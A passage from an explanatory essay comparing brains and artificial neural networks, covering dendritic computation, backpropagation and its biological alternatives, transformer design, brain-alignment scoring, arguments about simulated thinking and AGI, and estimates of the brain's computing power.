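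People often summarize this result as "one neuron is a deep network", which is slightly too strong. The neuron was simulated, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the networks' accuracy had almost levelled off at four layers. The number of layers needed also depends on how closely the network has to imitate the neuron. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed only two layers in 2003, but work from that period aimed to match a neuron's average firing rate, not the timing of each pulse.

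Human neurons may be even more complicated. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which networks of various depths imitated a simulated human neuron less accurately than a simulated rat neuron. It also describes a human dendrite that responds to either of two inputs but not to both together, a function called "exclusive or" that took three threshold units to compute.

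None of this gives the neuron a kind of computation that networks lack. Čevora (2019), in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an engineer can replace one complicated neuron with several simple units. The neuron's complexity then affects how many units a network needs more than what the network can compute, and the number of units matters for the scale claim.

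### Timing, chemistry and memory

Pulses are harder to reproduce in an artificial network because their timing can matter. Suppose each incoming pulse adds 0.7 to a neuron's voltage, the voltage halves every millisecond, and the neuron fires at 1. Two pulses one millisecond apart make it fire, because 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, but two pulses two milliseconds apart don't, because 0.175 + 0.7 = 0.875. An ordinary artificial unit doesn't track when its inputs arrive. However, if neurons send messages only through their firing rate, a single number can represent that rate. Čevora adds that a network can represent a pattern of pulses over ten moments as a pattern across ten units at one moment. Engineers can therefore include timing without pulses, though this takes more units.

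Neuromodulators change the method more directly. According to Quanta Magazine, they act more slowly and spread more widely than other signalling chemicals, adapting the brain to new situations over seconds to minutes. In the exclusive-or network, the "or" unit and the "and" unit received the same inputs but had different thresholds. A chemical that made the "or" unit harder to excite could make it compute "and" without changing any connections. A programmer can add a number that has the same effect. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University has proposed that networks with this kind of signal would be better at continual learning.

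Much less is known about glial cells, which neuroscientists long thought only supported neurons. Čevora notes that they also receive, process and pass on signals, but nobody understands what this contributes to computation, so we can't say which level the difference belongs to.

A synapse both stores a connection's strength and passes the signal, whereas an ordinary processor has to fetch each weight from memory before multiplying by it. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) survey chips that multiply where the weights are stored. These chips could save time and energy, but they do the same multiplication, so the location of memory is a difference in hardware rather than in computation.

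The brain's synapses also keep changing while it works. Developers usually train a language model and then keep its weights fixed, so the model can use new information in a prompt, but its weights don't change. Developers can resume training, but a network that learns new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, because the same weights are used for both. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Shankar and colleagues list it among the main unsolved problems. This difference in when learning happens is a difference of method, as is the difference in the rule by which each connection changes.

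### What backpropagation requires

A chess player who loses a game has to work out which moves were to blame. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) uses this example to introduce credit assignment, the problem of finding which parts of a system (in a brain or a network, which connections) should change.

Take a network with one input, x = 1, which reaches two hidden units, A and B, through weights of 0.5. Both units pass on 0.5. The output unit receives A with weight 2 and B with weight −1, so it gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The right answer was 1, so the output is 0.5 too low. Backpropagation sends this error back through the same weights:

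- A receives 0.5 × 2 = 1, so its input weight should rise.
- B receives 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so its input weight should fall.

If each weight moves by a tenth of its error signal times its input, A's input weight becomes 0.6 and B's becomes 0.45. The output weights become 2.025 and −0.975. The output is now about 0.78, which is closer to 1.

The calculation is easy, but it is hard to see how neurons could do it. The right signal for A depends on the strength of a synapse on another cell further along. Nerve fibres carry pulses one way, so the brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, and would have to keep their strengths matched to the first set as it learned. The error can also be negative, but a neuron cannot fire a negative number of times. And in the usual procedure the network finishes its answer before the errors travel back, whereas a brain never pauses for this.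 *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives similar reasons for the long-standing view that backpropagation is implausible in the cortex, namely that it needs global coordination, long-range communication and matching forward and backward weights.

A brain could more simply broadcast one signal to every cell, as dopamine neurons seem to do. But in the example, A should do more and B should do less, and both would receive the same "too low" signal. The cells could make small random changes and keep those that help, but with billions of connections that would be very slow.

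### Substitutes for backpropagation

Researchers have proposed several ways for a brain to send each neuron its own error. One, called feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random connections that don't have to match the forward weights. During training, the forward weights tend to adjust until the random signals become useful. *The brain as a blueprint* mentions another idea, that feedback from other brain areas combines with neuromodulators. The feedback could indicate how a cell contributed to a result, and the neuromodulators could indicate whether the result was good.

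Other proposals use the neuron's shape. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* presents a model in which each cell has a separate dendrite compartment. This compartment receives excitation from higher areas and inhibition from nearby cells, and the difference between them is the error. The model is based on experiments in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, where signals from the cortex guided learning, and electrical events in the dendrites caused the changes.

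In *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) instead use separate neurons to represent what is happening and to signal errors. The connections between areas in their model follow measurements from a macaque's visual cortex. The cells learn continuously, with no separate backward phase. In their simulations, the model learned across many areas, while models that compute errors in dendrites failed with more than two. Recordings give the idea some support, since neurons in people, monkeys, mice and birds respond to a mismatch between what was expected and what happened. But these responses don't necessarily control how synapses change.

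The best new evidence comes from an experiment that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in March 2026. Mark Harnett, Valerio Francioni and their colleagues connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a visual display. The mouse got a sugary reward when some of these neurons became more active and others less. Because the researchers had made this rule, they knew which way each neuron should change, which is normally impossible to know. The mice learned within a week. As they learned, the two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites, and when the researchers suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn.

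So at least some cortical neurons receive individual teaching signals, which a single broadcast could not provide. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking the brain can't do anything like backpropagation, but it doesn't show that the brain does backpropagation. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, like output units, and the difficult part of the algorithm is passing errors to units further back. The result also doesn't settle where the errors come from, because Max and colleagues say one version of their model also fits the earlier findings of Francioni's team. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* reports recordings from the outermost dendrites of mice learning to lick in a new direction, and links activity there to corrective movements. It describes the nature of any credit-assignment calculation in these dendrites as still unclear.

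None of the substitutes for backpropagation has trained anything close to the size of today's leading AI systems. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, find that the largest working systems still depend on backpropagation or close variants of it, even when their units send pulses. They attribute this partly to hardware. AI chips are best at large batches of identical multiplications, which suit backpropagation, and a learning rule that works well in tissue may run badly on them. The substitutes' poor record is therefore weak evidence about brains, but a good reason for engineers not to switch.

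### Why a transformer is unlike cortex

A transformer is built from ordinary artificial units, but its overall design is less brain-like than that of many earlier networks. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* identifies three main differences.

The first difference is that a transformer has no loops within a pass. Activity goes from the first layer to the last without returning, whereas in the cortex it circulates, and one moment's activity shapes the next. To write a second word, the transformer runs again with its first word added to the input. (Programs save some intermediate results, but only to avoid recomputing them.) The growing text serves as working memory. For this reason, Al Mubasher and Awad accept that one can call a transformer recurrent while it is producing text, though the loop runs through the text it has written.

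Transformers also handle time differently from brains. A transformer receives all the words of a prompt at once, each tagged with its position. It has the order of the words but no clock, so it can't wait ten seconds before answering unless another program does the waiting. Engineers chose this design because it connects distant words directly. In a network with loops, the training error has to travel back through every earlier step, and an error multiplied by 0.9 at each of 100 steps shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size.

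Those connections use an unusual multiplication. An ordinary connection multiplies an activity by a stored weight, but the transformer's "attention" multiplies two activities. For each word the network computes one list of numbers called a query and another called a key. It compares word i with word j like this:

score = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + qₙkₙ

Here q is the query of word i and k is the key of word j. In "the cat slept because it was tired", suppose the query for "it" is (1, 2), the key for "cat" is (2, 1) and the key for "slept" is (1, 0). The score is 4 for "cat" and 1 for "slept", and the network converts these scores into shares. If these were the only two words available and we left out a scaling step, "it" would get about 95% of its new information from "cat" and 5% from "slept".

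In a brain, this would be like setting a new connection strength for every sentence. The Transmitter calls the operation at best awkward for neurons. Some neurons can do something similar with signals that are either on or off, because multiplying such signals is the same as "and", and Shapira and colleagues describe dendrites that work as "and" gates. But a prompt of 1,000 words has about half a million pairs to compare, and no known circuit in the cortex compares every pair in this way.

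Shankar and colleagues, by contrast, say that transformer attention mirrors processes in the cortex, but the resemblance seems to be mostly in the name. People pay attention by favouring some information because of what they expect or intend, while a transformer calculates how strongly each word relates to the others. All three differences are at Marr's middle level, and they count against a strong version of the transfer claim, because the design of today's language models moved away from what neuroscientists knew about the cortex.

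### How to calculate a brain-alignment score

Different methods can still produce similar activity. To measure the similarity, researchers show the same pictures or sentences to an animal or person and to a network. A minimal example has one neuron and one artificial unit:

1. Fit a linear map. On three training pictures the unit's activity is 0, 1 and 2, and the neuron fires 1, 3 and 5 times. The best map is: spikes = 1 + 2 × activity.
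2. Test it on new pictures. The unit's activity is 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the map predicts 1, 3, 5 and 7 spikes. The neuron actually fires 3, 1, 7 and 5 times. The correlation between prediction and recording is 0.6.
3. Find the noise ceiling. A neuron doesn't respond identically each time it meets the same picture. If two sets of repeats correlate at 0.64, even a perfect model could reach only √0.64 = 0.8.
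4. Divide. The score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

Real studies use thousands of units and many neurons. Some square the result to get the share of explainable variance, which would be 56% here, so two papers can report quite different numbers for the same fit.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects accounted for about half of the explainable variance in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to objects. It did much better than earlier models, even though nobody had trained it on brain recordings. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) put today's models at about 90% on common tests of the same area, but they measure this against how well one animal's brain predicts another's. If a second monkey scored 0.8 in the example above, the network's 0.75 would be 94% of that. By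 this standard, models also reach nearly 90% for the visual cortex of mice, but they fall far below that for part of the frontal cortex in monkeys and clearly below it for brain scans of people listening to sounds.

The best-known result for language is from 2021, when Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings. The best transformers predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in scans of people reading sentences, but the scans were so noisy that the ceiling, which counted as 100%, was a correlation of about 0.3. Feather and colleagues still list language among the areas where models fall short of the agreement between people, so how well models match the brain depends on which recordings and which ceiling one uses.

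### What the scores may be measuring

In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings from the 2021 study. Brain scans change slowly, so two sentences read a few seconds apart produce similar scans whatever they mean. If researchers split the sentences at random into training and test sets, many test sentences will have been read close in time to a training sentence. With such a split, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted the scans better than the language models did. Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole blocks of text for testing. Sentence length and position in the passage now accounted for the surprisingly good scores of untrained transformers. For a trained model, these two features and the meanings of individual words explained most of the score. Context and sentence structure, which language models are impressive for handling, added only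 a little.

Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers made a similar complaint about vision scores, arguing that networks predict activity in the monkey's object area largely from the backgrounds of the pictures. Feather and colleagues reply that the area responds to more than the type of object, so a good model should pick up those other features too. This is a fair reply if the goal is to predict the area's activity, but it leaves open whether networks and monkeys recognise objects in the same way. Networks also still often fail to match people's pattern of successes and mistakes.

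Very different models can also get similar scores for predicting brain activity. Colin Conwell and colleagues compared a large collection of vision networks and found that transformers did about as well as networks modelled loosely on the visual cortex when other things were equal. Adding biological detail doesn't reliably raise the scores either. Feather and colleagues note that networks that signal with pulses often predict brain activity worse than ordinary ones, although some other biological features have helped. If networks that use such different methods score about the same, we can't tell from the scores which method the brain uses.

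Feather and colleagues propose a stricter standard called the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if it differs from an animal, in both behaviour and internal activity, no more than animals differ from each other. In the formal version, researchers compare the distances between animals with the distances from the model to each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

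The first condition is easy to meet when data are scarce. With three monkeys and a symmetrical measure, there are three distances in each set. Even if all of the model's distances are larger than all of the monkeys', the result is not significant at the usual 5% level, because complete separation in either direction would happen by chance in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements. The test then depends entirely on the second condition. Feather and colleagues accept that small samples make the test lenient, and they recommend collecting more recordings. They also leave the choice of measure to the researcher, so passing with a linear map doesn't guarantee passing with a stricter comparison.

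Interventions are a better check, as they were for the fly's compass. Researchers have used vision networks to design pictures meant to drive particular neurons in monkeys and mice, and language models to choose sentences that raise or lower activity in people's language areas. The predictions were accurate enough to control the response. A measure of how recently someone read a sentence couldn't provide that control, so at least part of the resemblance is real.

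### Shared principles or shared data?

A real resemblance could have several causes. Čevora thinks it comes from design, because engineers built the networks to recognise pictures in stages, so it isn't surprising that those stages match the brain's. This explains part of the result for networks based on the visual cortex, but it explains less for vision transformers, which match the brain about as well without that design.

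Training data could explain more of the resemblance. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and they took and chose most of the photographs used to train vision models. This is a serious problem for the language results, because a model that predicts human sentences well may resemble a brain only because it has picked up patterns that human brains put there. Similarly, an aeroplane trained on recordings of birds in flight might resemble a bird even if its designers had never seen one.

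The explanation fits some other cases badly. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* compared recordings from squirrel monkeys with networks trained to turn human speech into text. At some recording sites, the networks explained nearly all of the explainable variance. The monkeys had never learned to transcribe speech, so shared language training can't explain the match. More likely, the features of sound that help with speech also help with hearing in general. Feather and colleagues report that training networks on more pictures makes them behave more like people, but doesn't seem to be enough to bring their internal activity closer to the brain's.

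Brains and artificial neural networks probably share some principles, at least in the early stages of seeing and hearing. These principles would be like lift in that the structure of the world, not the material of the machine, makes certain solutions good. But unlike with lift, we have no equation to predict which features a brain and a network will both develop, so for now the term "shared principles" only describes the agreement between them and doesn't explain it.

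The agreement also concerns what brains and networks represent much more than how they learned it. Backpropagation and a cortical learning rule might reach the same features, as a propeller and a flapping wing both produce thrust. This result is mixed for the transfer claim. If engineers can reach the brain's solutions by training a network on the right task, then they don't need neuroscientists to describe those solutions in those areas. The brain would have more to offer where networks still fail to match it, provided that engineers also want what it does there.

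## Is simulated thinking real thinking, when simulated flight is not flight?

Someone who flies from Melbourne to London in a flight simulator is still in Melbourne afterwards. But someone who types 27 + 15 into a simulated calculator, a program that imitates the circuits of a pocket one, gets 42 and has no reason to repeat the sum on a real calculator. An AI program can therefore think if thinking is like adding, but can only simulate thinking if it is like flying.

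### Medium independence

A process is medium independent if it is defined by a pattern among states, whatever those states are made of, so that different materials can carry out the same process. This is a stronger condition than there being several ways to do something. Birds and aeroplanes fly with different parts, but both need air to hold up their weight, so flight is not medium independent. Addition is medium independent, because a shop till, an abacus and a child with a pencil can all add without producing any physical effect in common.

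A program that simulates the Wrights' 1903 Flyer can correctly calculate that the plane's wings produce 3,340 newtons of lift, but this doesn't lift anything, because the computer's memory contains only a representation of the force. A simulated calculator also produces only a representation of a number, such as 42, but so does a real one. A simulation produces representations of a process's results, so it is as good as the real process only if those results are themselves representations.

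| Process | What has to happen | Does a simulation do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Air holds up a body's weight | No |
| Fire | Fuel combines with oxygen and gives off heat | No |
| Digestion | Chemicals break food into molecules the body can absorb | No |
| Addition | Symbols for two numbers lead to a symbol for their sum | Yes |
| Chess | A player answers an opponent's moves with legal ones | Yes |
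| Proof | Each line follows by a rule from axioms or earlier lines | Yes |

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, explain the difference with Marr's levels. A simulation keeps a thing's mathematical relationships and discards its material, so it reproduces the thing itself only if that thing depends on the problem and the algorithm and not on the physical parts. For example, they write that digital currency is real currency, but a simulated tikka masala is not a tikka masala.

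You can put this condition in symbols. Let g(s) be the stage of the algorithm that a physical state s has reached. A property P survives a change of material if, for any two physical states s and t:

g(s) = g(t) implies P(s) = P(t)

When a cash register and a child have both just carried the 1, they have the same partial sum but different temperatures, so the partial sum passes the test and temperature fails.

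Some activities are part physical and part thinking. In flight, staying in the air is physical, but piloting is largely deciding how to move the controls. Engineers test autopilot software in simulators and then run the same software in aircraft. No aircraft turns during a simulation, but the software makes the same decision to turn that it would make in the air.

### The argument that intelligence belongs with addition

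The argument for putting intelligence in the lower half of the table goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence produces things like decisions, sentences and plans.
2. These are the same whatever produced them. A checkmate is a checkmate whether a person or a program finds it.
3. A system is generally intelligent if it produces good ones reliably across most intellectual tasks, including tasks that are new to it.
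4. A computer could in principle do this about as well as a person.
5. So a computer could in principle be generally intelligent.

Premise 2 has exceptions. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues that people really do converse with language models. For example, a researcher proposes a hypothesis, the model objects, the researcher disputes the objection, and the model reformulates it. A book can't do that, because its text stays the same whatever the reader asks. But Denis accepts that a model may write a promise without committing itself to anything, and that its apologies needn't express remorse. A promise is worth having partly because of who made it. This isn't true of a translation or a travel plan, and most intellectual work is more like those.

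The same sentence can also come from very different processes. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) say that we can learn roughly as much about human language from language models as we can about bird flight from aeroplanes. By their figures, children meet at most about ten million words or word fragments a year, while developers trained the language model GPT-3 on 300 billion, or 30,000 years' worth at that rate. This difference is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of how children learn language. It doesn't count against premise 2, because a till's totals are correct even though we can learn little from the till about how children learn arithmetic.

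Premise 3 is the most philosophically important because it makes intelligence a matter of performance. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) rejects it. One of its thought experiments describes a "Memorizing Scholar" who gives correct answers but isn't intelligent, because the answers aren't coordinated. The paper also requires that a system generate new structures and sustain an identity through time. But premise 3 already excludes a scholar who has only memorised answers, since that scholar would fail at new tasks. Someone who can't connect one answer with the next would also do badly at long projects. The remaining disagreement is over whether a system that does all these things as well as a person could still lack intelligence by some further standard. One can define intelligence that way, but such a system would meet the usual definition of AGI.

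That definition also doesn't cover two questions that people often confuse with it: whether a system understands, in the sense that its words mean something to it, and whether it is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system. Chandaria and colleagues treat intelligence and consciousness as separate in principle, although they think the features that suggest one overlap with those needed for the other. In their illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the starting assumptions. Performance is much easier to check, because you can set a task and mark the result.

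### Searle's storm

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, points out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench them or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) adds the example of simulated digestion when presenting his argument. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes a perfect simulation that predicts every lightning strike and every inch of rain without the code getting damp. It argues that a complete account of what the brain does would likewise leave out why pain feels like anything.

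Chandaria and colleagues reply that the storm analogy works only if the mind is like a hurricane and not like a calculator, which is the question in dispute. But Searle anticipated the objection that minds, unlike storms, process information. He says that if processing information includes knowing what it means, computers don't do it, and if it doesn't, stomachs and rainstorms do it too. The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because stricter definitions of computation, such as Chalmers's and Maley's, can distinguish a calculator from a stomach without assuming that the calculator knows anything.

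In his other argument, which doesn't depend on storms, Searle imagines sitting in a room with rules, written in English, for matching one string of Chinese characters to another. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules would have nothing he lacks, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either. One reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the person in it doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese.

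Philosophers still disagree about this, but an engineer who cares only about performance doesn't have to take a side, because Searle stipulates that the room gives the right answers. He argues that good performance doesn't prove understanding, which doesn't affect premises 3 and 4. He says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", where intentionality means being about something. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and denied only that running a program is enough.

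Whether a simulation can be conscious is still disputed. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a film of a brain isn't conscious, and that a device that copies only outward behaviour may not be. But it argues that these cases don't rule out consciousness in an artificial system with the brain's own pattern of cause and effect, and that calling such a system a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

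### Hales and the missing precedent

Hales, the engineer and neuroscientist who wrote the phlogiston essay in The Conversation, uses cases like fire to argue that AGI on a computer would be unprecedented. If a computer model of fire were fire, the computer would burst into flames. He compares AGI researchers to people who have spent some 60 years building better flight simulators and are puzzled each time to find themselves still in Melbourne. He wants engineers to build the physics of the brain, including the electromagnetic fields through which neurons affect one another.

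But there are precedents. Only brains added numbers until people built mechanical calculators in the seventeenth century. Hales himself gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of AI that works, and it actually beat the world champion rather than simulating a win. He is right that these were narrow abilities, and that nobody had reproduced the whole range of a human mind. But his precedents are fire and flight, which we define by their physical effects, so we can't infer from them what to expect of thinking, which we may define differently.

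If the brain's electromagnetic fields affect when neurons fire, a program that ignores them might get the brain's behaviour wrong. A programmer could then have the program calculate the fields too. This would make the program slower, but it is no reason to think that only real fields could produce a good chess move.

### Arguments from metabolism and the living body

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that life is what programs lack. A living cell continually rebuilds the parts that keep it going, a process biologists call autopoiesis, and it dies if it stops. An animal therefore has something at stake. Hunger and pain make its situation matter to it, whereas engineers assign a robot its goals. Bishop and Nasuto call a machine with sensors and motors attached to a controller a "tin-can robot" and say that better sensors will never give it a stake in anything.

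They use this mainly as an argument about consciousness and understanding. They write of the tin-can robot that "The behaviour is real", while the understanding is not. They also allow that a machine with the right physical organisation might be conscious. So someone could accept their whole case and still expect computers to match people at most intellectual tasks.

Two of their points could affect performance. The first is about chemistry. ATP, the molecule that fuels a neuron, also acts as a signal outside the cell, where it breaks down into adenosine, which tends to quieten neurons over a longer period. How readily a neuron fires now therefore depends partly on how hard it has been working. Bishop and Nasuto contrast this with ordinary computers, whose states depend on program and input and not on the machine's energetic history. This is true of the hardware, but a program can keep a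 history of its own. For example, it could give each simulated neuron a fatigue level F and update it at every step:

new F = 0.99 × old F + 1 if the neuron has just fired

The neuron's threshold could then rise with its fatigue, F. After 100 steps without firing, about 37% of that fatigue would remain, so the neuron's past would affect its behaviour for a long time. The program's neurons would tire and recover even though it would use no ATP.

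The second point is about agency. Bishop and Nasuto cite defenders of computational explanation who say that today's language models are not cognitive agents, because they lack perception directed at the world, an integrated loop of action, and the ability to manage their own goals and revise their models independently. These would be serious gaps in an AGI. But each missing ability is something a system does, so engineers can try to build it, and the list doesn't show that building it requires a metabolism.

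Bishop and Nasuto also describe a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with living rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but the robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the organisation of a whole organism. The experiment is weak evidence, since nobody would expect a small culture of cells to show much understanding even if metabolism were irrelevant.

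A machine might still learn best if it has a body with needs. That would be a reason to give it something like a body and needs, and both could be simulated if only their effect on learning mattered.

### Could anyone model a brain well enough?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue against premise 4 in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and Rapaport (2023) sets out their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to build software that emulates the human "neurocognitive system", a complex system. Mathematics can't predict what complex systems will do, they argue, because averaging over time loses information about them and their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. Even an approximate model fails, because its errors grow exponentially. They conclude that AGI is as impossible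 as a perpetual motion machine.

Rapaport, a computer scientist who works on AI, replies that they have shown at most that nobody can do it with today's mathematics. To rule out all future mathematics, they would need a proof like the one that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Instead they cite physicists, such as Richard Feynman, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics was impossible. Rapaport adds that a textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems calls such systems algorithmic.

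In his other reply, which seems more important, Rapaport distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour from emulating it. A machine simulates the behaviour if it does what the person would do in each situation, by any method. To emulate it, the machine must also follow the same steps. Landgrebe and Smith demand a nearly perfect emulation. Rapaport argues that AGI needs only a simulation, and that it doesn't have to match any particular person, because human intelligence covers a range and a machine only has to fall within it. People drive cars and hold conversations with very incomplete models of the world, and they make mistakes. He thinks a complete model might even be a handicap, since nobody could act while attending to everything.

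If exponentially growing errors stop a model from predicting what a particular person's brain will do, that doesn't mean the model has lost the ability to think. Suppose the model starts out wrong by one part in a billion, and the error doubles every tenth of a second. After three seconds it has doubled 30 times, and 2³⁰ is about a billion, so the model no longer predicts what that brain will do. But if brains are this sensitive, a sip of coffee would change the real brain's course just as quickly, without taking away the person's intelligence. Similarly, weather programs can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day three months from now, but they still produce storms that move like real ones.

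This reply works for small errors in the starting state. If the equations were wrong, they could push the model into states that no healthy brain enters, and its answers might become nonsense. So Landgrebe and Smith could still be right about any particular attempt to model a brain, but that wouldn't make AGI impossible unless modelling a brain were the only way to build it.

Events have also gone against their claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. In July 2023, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. He also thought statistical learning would need help from other methods, including hand-written rules for common sense.

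### Does the brain have to be a computer?

People usually state the possibility claim as a consequence of the premise that brains compute. There are two ways to read what it needs:

- The brain's own processes are computations.
- A program can work out what the brain does closely enough to perform as well.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, similarly distinguishes the theory that the mind is a digital computer from the weaker thesis that a digital computer can model mental processes. Even if a computer can model a hurricane, he says, that doesn't make the hurricane a computational system.

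The second reading is weaker, because it can be true when the first is false. If the brain runs an algorithm, a universal computer can run it too, so the first reading brings the second with it (at least for digital computation). The reverse doesn't hold. Take the voltage of a neuron that is leaking charge. It falls smoothly, with no steps and no instructions, and after a certain time it is down to 1/e, or about 0.3679, of its starting value. A program can only approximate this in steps:

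| Number of steps | Calculation | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9¹⁰ | 0.3487 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.99¹⁰⁰ | 0.3660 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.3677 | 0.05% |

A program can approximate the leak as closely as anyone likes, whether or not the leak is itself a computation. So a computer might reproduce what the brain does even if Brette is right that the brain is more like a tent than a row of dominoes.

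How accurate a simulation must be depends on what it is for. A chess player chooses one move out of a few dozen, so an error that doesn't change the choice has no effect on the game. The brain's signals are noisy and people still think well, so their abilities probably don't depend on details much finer than the noise. The second reading is therefore sufficient for performance, but not for consciousness if Searle or Bishop and Nasuto are right, because on their views consciousness depends on the physical process, however accurately someone can calculate its results.

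The second reading could still be false. *Machines of Meaning* mentions the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that intelligence and consciousness depend on unknown quantum processes in the brain, and that nothing built another way could do the same. This objection applies to what a machine can do as well as to whether it is conscious. Ordinary quantum physics wouldn't support it, because a computer can calculate that physics to any desired accuracy, though sometimes very slowly. His argument requires a process that people use when they think and that no algorithm can even approximate. As Richards and Lillicrap said, nobody has convincingly shown a person solving a problem that no algorithm can solve.

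If the second reading is enough, the possibility claim depends less on the computer comparison than its supporters tend to suppose. A program can closely simulate a bird's flight too, so being open to simulation doesn't set the brain apart from the bird. The difference is that people want a wing to hold something up, which no calculation can do, whereas they want a mind to supply answers, which a calculation can. But a program that could match a person in principle might need a thousand years for each answer, so whether anyone could use it depends on how much computing it takes.

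## How much computing power does a brain use, and has AI matched it?

Asking how many operations per second a brain performs makes sense only if the brain computes. A looser question is how much computing a machine would need to do the brain's work, which requires only that calculation can produce the same results. Neither question is useful for flight, because wings don't perform operations, and an engineer couldn't choose an engine by counting the operations needed to simulate a wingbeat.

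Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, answers the looser version of the question. He assumes that a powerful enough computer can perform any cognitive task a person can, but not that neurons do anything like arithmetic. He measures computing speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (a million billion) would be enough, given the right software. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

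Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are sufficient for such a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer. He also warns that his numbers are back-of-the-envelope calculations and that his training is in philosophy, not neuroscience.

### Counting spikes at synapses

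Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals. Each time a neuron's pulse, or spike, reaches a synapse, a computer model has to work out the effect on the receiving cell. The cost of doing this is:

FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
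| FLOP per spike at each synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP per second | 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

The low and high columns are Carlsmith's figures. The middle column is the midpoint of each range on a scale of powers of ten, and its result matches his central estimate.

He assumes a lower firing rate than many earlier writers, some of whom assumed 100 spikes per second, mainly because of the energy that firing requires. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they may be biased towards the most active cells. Several of the experts preferred rates between 1 and 10 spikes per second, and a rate of 10 would raise the top of the range to 10¹⁸.

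One FLOP per spike is enough for the simplest model, in which a spike adds the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. The extra factor of 100 allows for complications, such as the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP. The model must also compute whether each cell fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to a million FLOP per second for this in each of about 10¹¹ neurons, which again totals 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks learning could plausibly fit within the same budget. The model would also have to include chemicals that drift between cells, like those in the worm, but he doubts they would add much because they act more slowly and less precisely than spikes.

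The answer depends on how much detail a model of the brain needs. If every neuron required an artificial network like the seven-layer one that Beniaguev and colleagues trained, the brain might take about 10²¹ FLOP per second, or ten billion for each neuron. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave figures from 10¹⁵ for a coarse model to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Marr's cash register shows why the largest figures may be irrelevant. Simulating every molecule in the register would take an enormous computer, but a child can do its sums on paper.

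### Comparing tissue with a program

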